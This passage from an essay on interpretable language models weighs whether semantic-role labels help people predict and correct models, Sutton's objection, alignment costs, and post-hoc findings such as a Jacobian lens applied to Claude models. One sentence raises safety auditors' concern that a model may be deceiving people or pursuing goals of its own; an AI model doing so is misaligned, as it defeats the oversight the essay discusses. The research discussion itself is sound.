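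The third premise is about what people can do with a category. Someone may be able to define "agent" but not predict what a model will write when its agent block changes. Developers in this field have mostly tested their designs with classifiers, interventions and other language models as judges, so the premise is almost untested for linguistic labels.

The closest evidence comes from simpler models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions extensive experiments with people using interpretable models and explanations, with "sometimes nonintuitive results". In one set, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too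 much information. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often trusted interpretability tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

These experiments show that helping people predict a model is different from helping them correct it, and that a designer can't assume a design will do either. They involved tables of numbers, though, so they don't show that role labels would fail.

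A direct test could use a model with separate blocks for semantic roles. One group of people would see the blocks with their linguistic names, a second would see the same blocks with names like "block 7", and a third would see only the text. All three groups would get the same examples of edits to the model and their results, then predict the results of new edits and try to repair sentences in which the model had confused who did what. If the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third, the separation would be useful but the linguistic names would add nothing. The test should include people with no training in linguistics.

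### Correct labels on a false statement

A model could satisfy the first three premises and still write something false. For example, it might have separate blocks for ARG0, the predicate, ARG1 and purpose. Each block holds the right phrase, later layers use all four, and the person inspecting the model understands the labels. The model could still write the false sentence "animals require helium for survival" with every label correct, including "animals" in the ARG0 block and "helium" in the ARG1 block.

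The labels explain part of this output. They show that the model treats helium as the thing required and where to intervene, since putting "oxygen" in the ARG1 block corrects the sentence. But the true sentence has the same four labels, so no rule based only on the labels can distinguish it from the false one. Rudin gives a similar example with images. Maps of the image regions a classifier used were essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so they couldn't explain why it would choose one over the other.

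| Question about the false sentence | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| According to the sentence, what do animals need? | The ARG1 label |
| Why is the verb "require" and not "requires"? | A label for grammatical number |
| Why "helium" and not "oxygen"? | The facts the model has stored, or the training text behind them |
| Does the model also encode that the claim is false? | A representation of truth |

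Inference types can help locate some errors. Suppose the model then concludes that birds require helium, and the step is labeled argument substitution. An inspector can see that the model only replaced "animals" with "birds", and can look for the mistake in the premise that animals require helium. The label is less useful for "penguins can fly", where both premises sound true and the substitution itself is the mistake.

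People can learn more about a falsehood from Wong and colleagues' programs, because the programs contain claims about the world as well as the structure of sentences. A false answer must come from a bad translation, a false assumption in the program or an error in the inference, and a person can check each of these. If the language model wrote "helium" where the sentence had "oxygen", a person could see the mistake in the program but not why the model made it. The demonstrations are also small teaching examples about topics such as family trees and kitchen objects, and Wong and colleagues present the framework as a proposal for future work.

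Whether the categories cover enough therefore depends on the question. In a lease, "the tenant pays the landlord" and "the landlord pays the tenant" differ only in who has which role, so role labels would show a translation that swapped them. Zhang acknowledges that his framework assumes shallow semantic roles can capture the meaning of a sentence, and that it needs to cover more of syntax. But even a complete theory of syntax would not explain "helium". People who audit models for safety also want to know whether a model is deceiving someone or pursuing a goal of its own, which labels such as "noun phrase" and "agent" don't show.

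### Sutton's objection

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps for a while but eventually loses to general methods that exploit more computation. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and phonemes. Parse trees are the same sort of knowledge, and in models with one billion parameters they improved general ability little more than meaningless pause tokens did.

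The usual reply to Sutton is that interpretability is a separate aim from performance. Wong and colleagues write that even if language models improve with scale, engineers may still want a separate reasoning engine so that they can supervise and verify each part. Sutton's evidence concerns which systems perform best, so it doesn't count against accepting a slightly worse model in return for one that people can check. But if the interpretable model is much worse, most people will use the stronger one, and studying the interpretable model won't explain what the stronger one does.

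Rudin argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. However, Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age. A language model receives text as tokens and has to construct most of the meaningful features itself. Rudin does argue that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, so interpretable language models won't necessarily be less accurate either.

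Making representations match human concepts can reduce a model's capability and require work to label data. Gao and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They note that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, so the tax on a very large model is unknown.

Designers can reduce the loss of capability with side channels, such as Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts and residual. Gao and colleagues still count such models as intrinsically interpretable, but describe them as giving up some structural fidelity for capability. The more information passes through the side channels, the less of the model's behaviour depends on the labels, which weakens the second premise.

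Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for the simple schemes researchers devise to describe them. This is a reason to doubt that linguistic categories could ever cover enough of what a model does, even if interpretability is a separate aim. Designers could answer this better by claiming less, for example that roles explain errors about who did what to whom.

### Structure found after training

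The last part of the argument is that post-hoc interpretability would do worse. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, compares current methods to reading tea leaves. He is the chief executive of Guide Labs, which builds an alternative to them, but he cites evidence. After researchers randomised the last layer of an image model, 15 methods that mark the influential parts of an input still produced plausible pictures. Sparse autoencoders with random components matched trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and editing, and autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features. Adebayo argues that ordinary training puts no constraints on how a model organises its knowledge, so researchers can't know which structure their tools should look for.

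Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a strong reason to doubt that this is true in general. In July 2026 they reported finding representations with readable labels inside Anthropic's Claude models, which have no built-in blocks for those labels. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in the hidden states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the hidden state affects the final hidden states, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

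$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying J by the model's output matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so each vector has a word as its label. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on a single context.

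Given "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows the word "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state, the model's answer changed to "6". If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), this swap would change a state of (3, 1, 5) to (1, 3, 5). On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

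They also represented the intermediate concepts by a method that didn't use the lens, and split each representation in two. The part that a few lens vectors could reproduce typically explained only 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%, or 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates fixed. So the labelled part is small but has most of the effect on the answer, even though no designer reserved a place for it.

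This refutes the claim that people can find usable labels only in a model designed to have them, but it doesn't show that post-hoc methods find everything. The lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states. In a broader test that swapped arguments such as "France" and "China" across 16 kinds of question, the right new answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, which probably excludes labels like "noun phrase". Outside researchers can't repeat the work on Claude because its weights aren't public, although Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

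The results on grammar are the most relevant to linguistic grounding. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, it chose "unacceptable", and "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When it was asked for the word's part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens while it read the same passage. The model respected the grammar in both cases.

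Another experiment shows that a visible label can also be irrelevant to the task. The model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it was asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap, so the label did not explain the continuation.

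Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. The model became much worse at multi-step reasoning, but its judgments of sentence acceptability barely changed. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that the features outside the space of lens vectors were mostly low-level syntactic and bookkeeping ones. The lens is therefore good at finding what a model is reasoning about but poor at finding the grammar it uses automatically. Linguistically grounded design may have a role here, though other post-hoc methods do find directions for number and tense.

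Nobody has yet compared the two approaches fairly. A fair comparison would train a model with built-in roles and an ordinary model on the same text, then apply the best available post-hoc method to the ordinary one. Researchers could then measure how precisely people can change an agent in each model and how well they can predict the result. Gao and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary. Post-hoc tools can check whether a designed component performs its labeled function, and built-in structure can make the tools' findings more faithful to the model.

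### When only some of the premises hold

If a model represents roles but doesn't use them, it can still label the roles in a text for a linguist, but those labels won't explain what the model writes.

If the model also uses these categories, people can control it better without a full explanation of its behaviour. Someone could replace "helium" with "oxygen" without knowing why the model chose "helium". Adebayo reports a similar result for topics. Suppressing selected concepts in Steerling-8B reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. This is a company's own figure, and it doesn't involve grammar. If the figure is right, the control is valuable but incomplete, and the drop doesn't explain why the model produced harmful outputs. This kind of control isn't enough to predict how a model will behave in a new situation.

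If the argument fails only on coverage, the categories can still correctly explain particular errors, such as a translation that reverses tenant and landlord. The designer should then claim interpretability for those errors and not for the whole model.

If cost is the only obstacle, a small grounded model could still be useful in research. Its designer knows where the model represents the agent of a sentence, so researchers can check whether a post-hoc method finds that representation. If the method misses it, the method's failure to find one in an ordinary model is only weak evidence that none exists.
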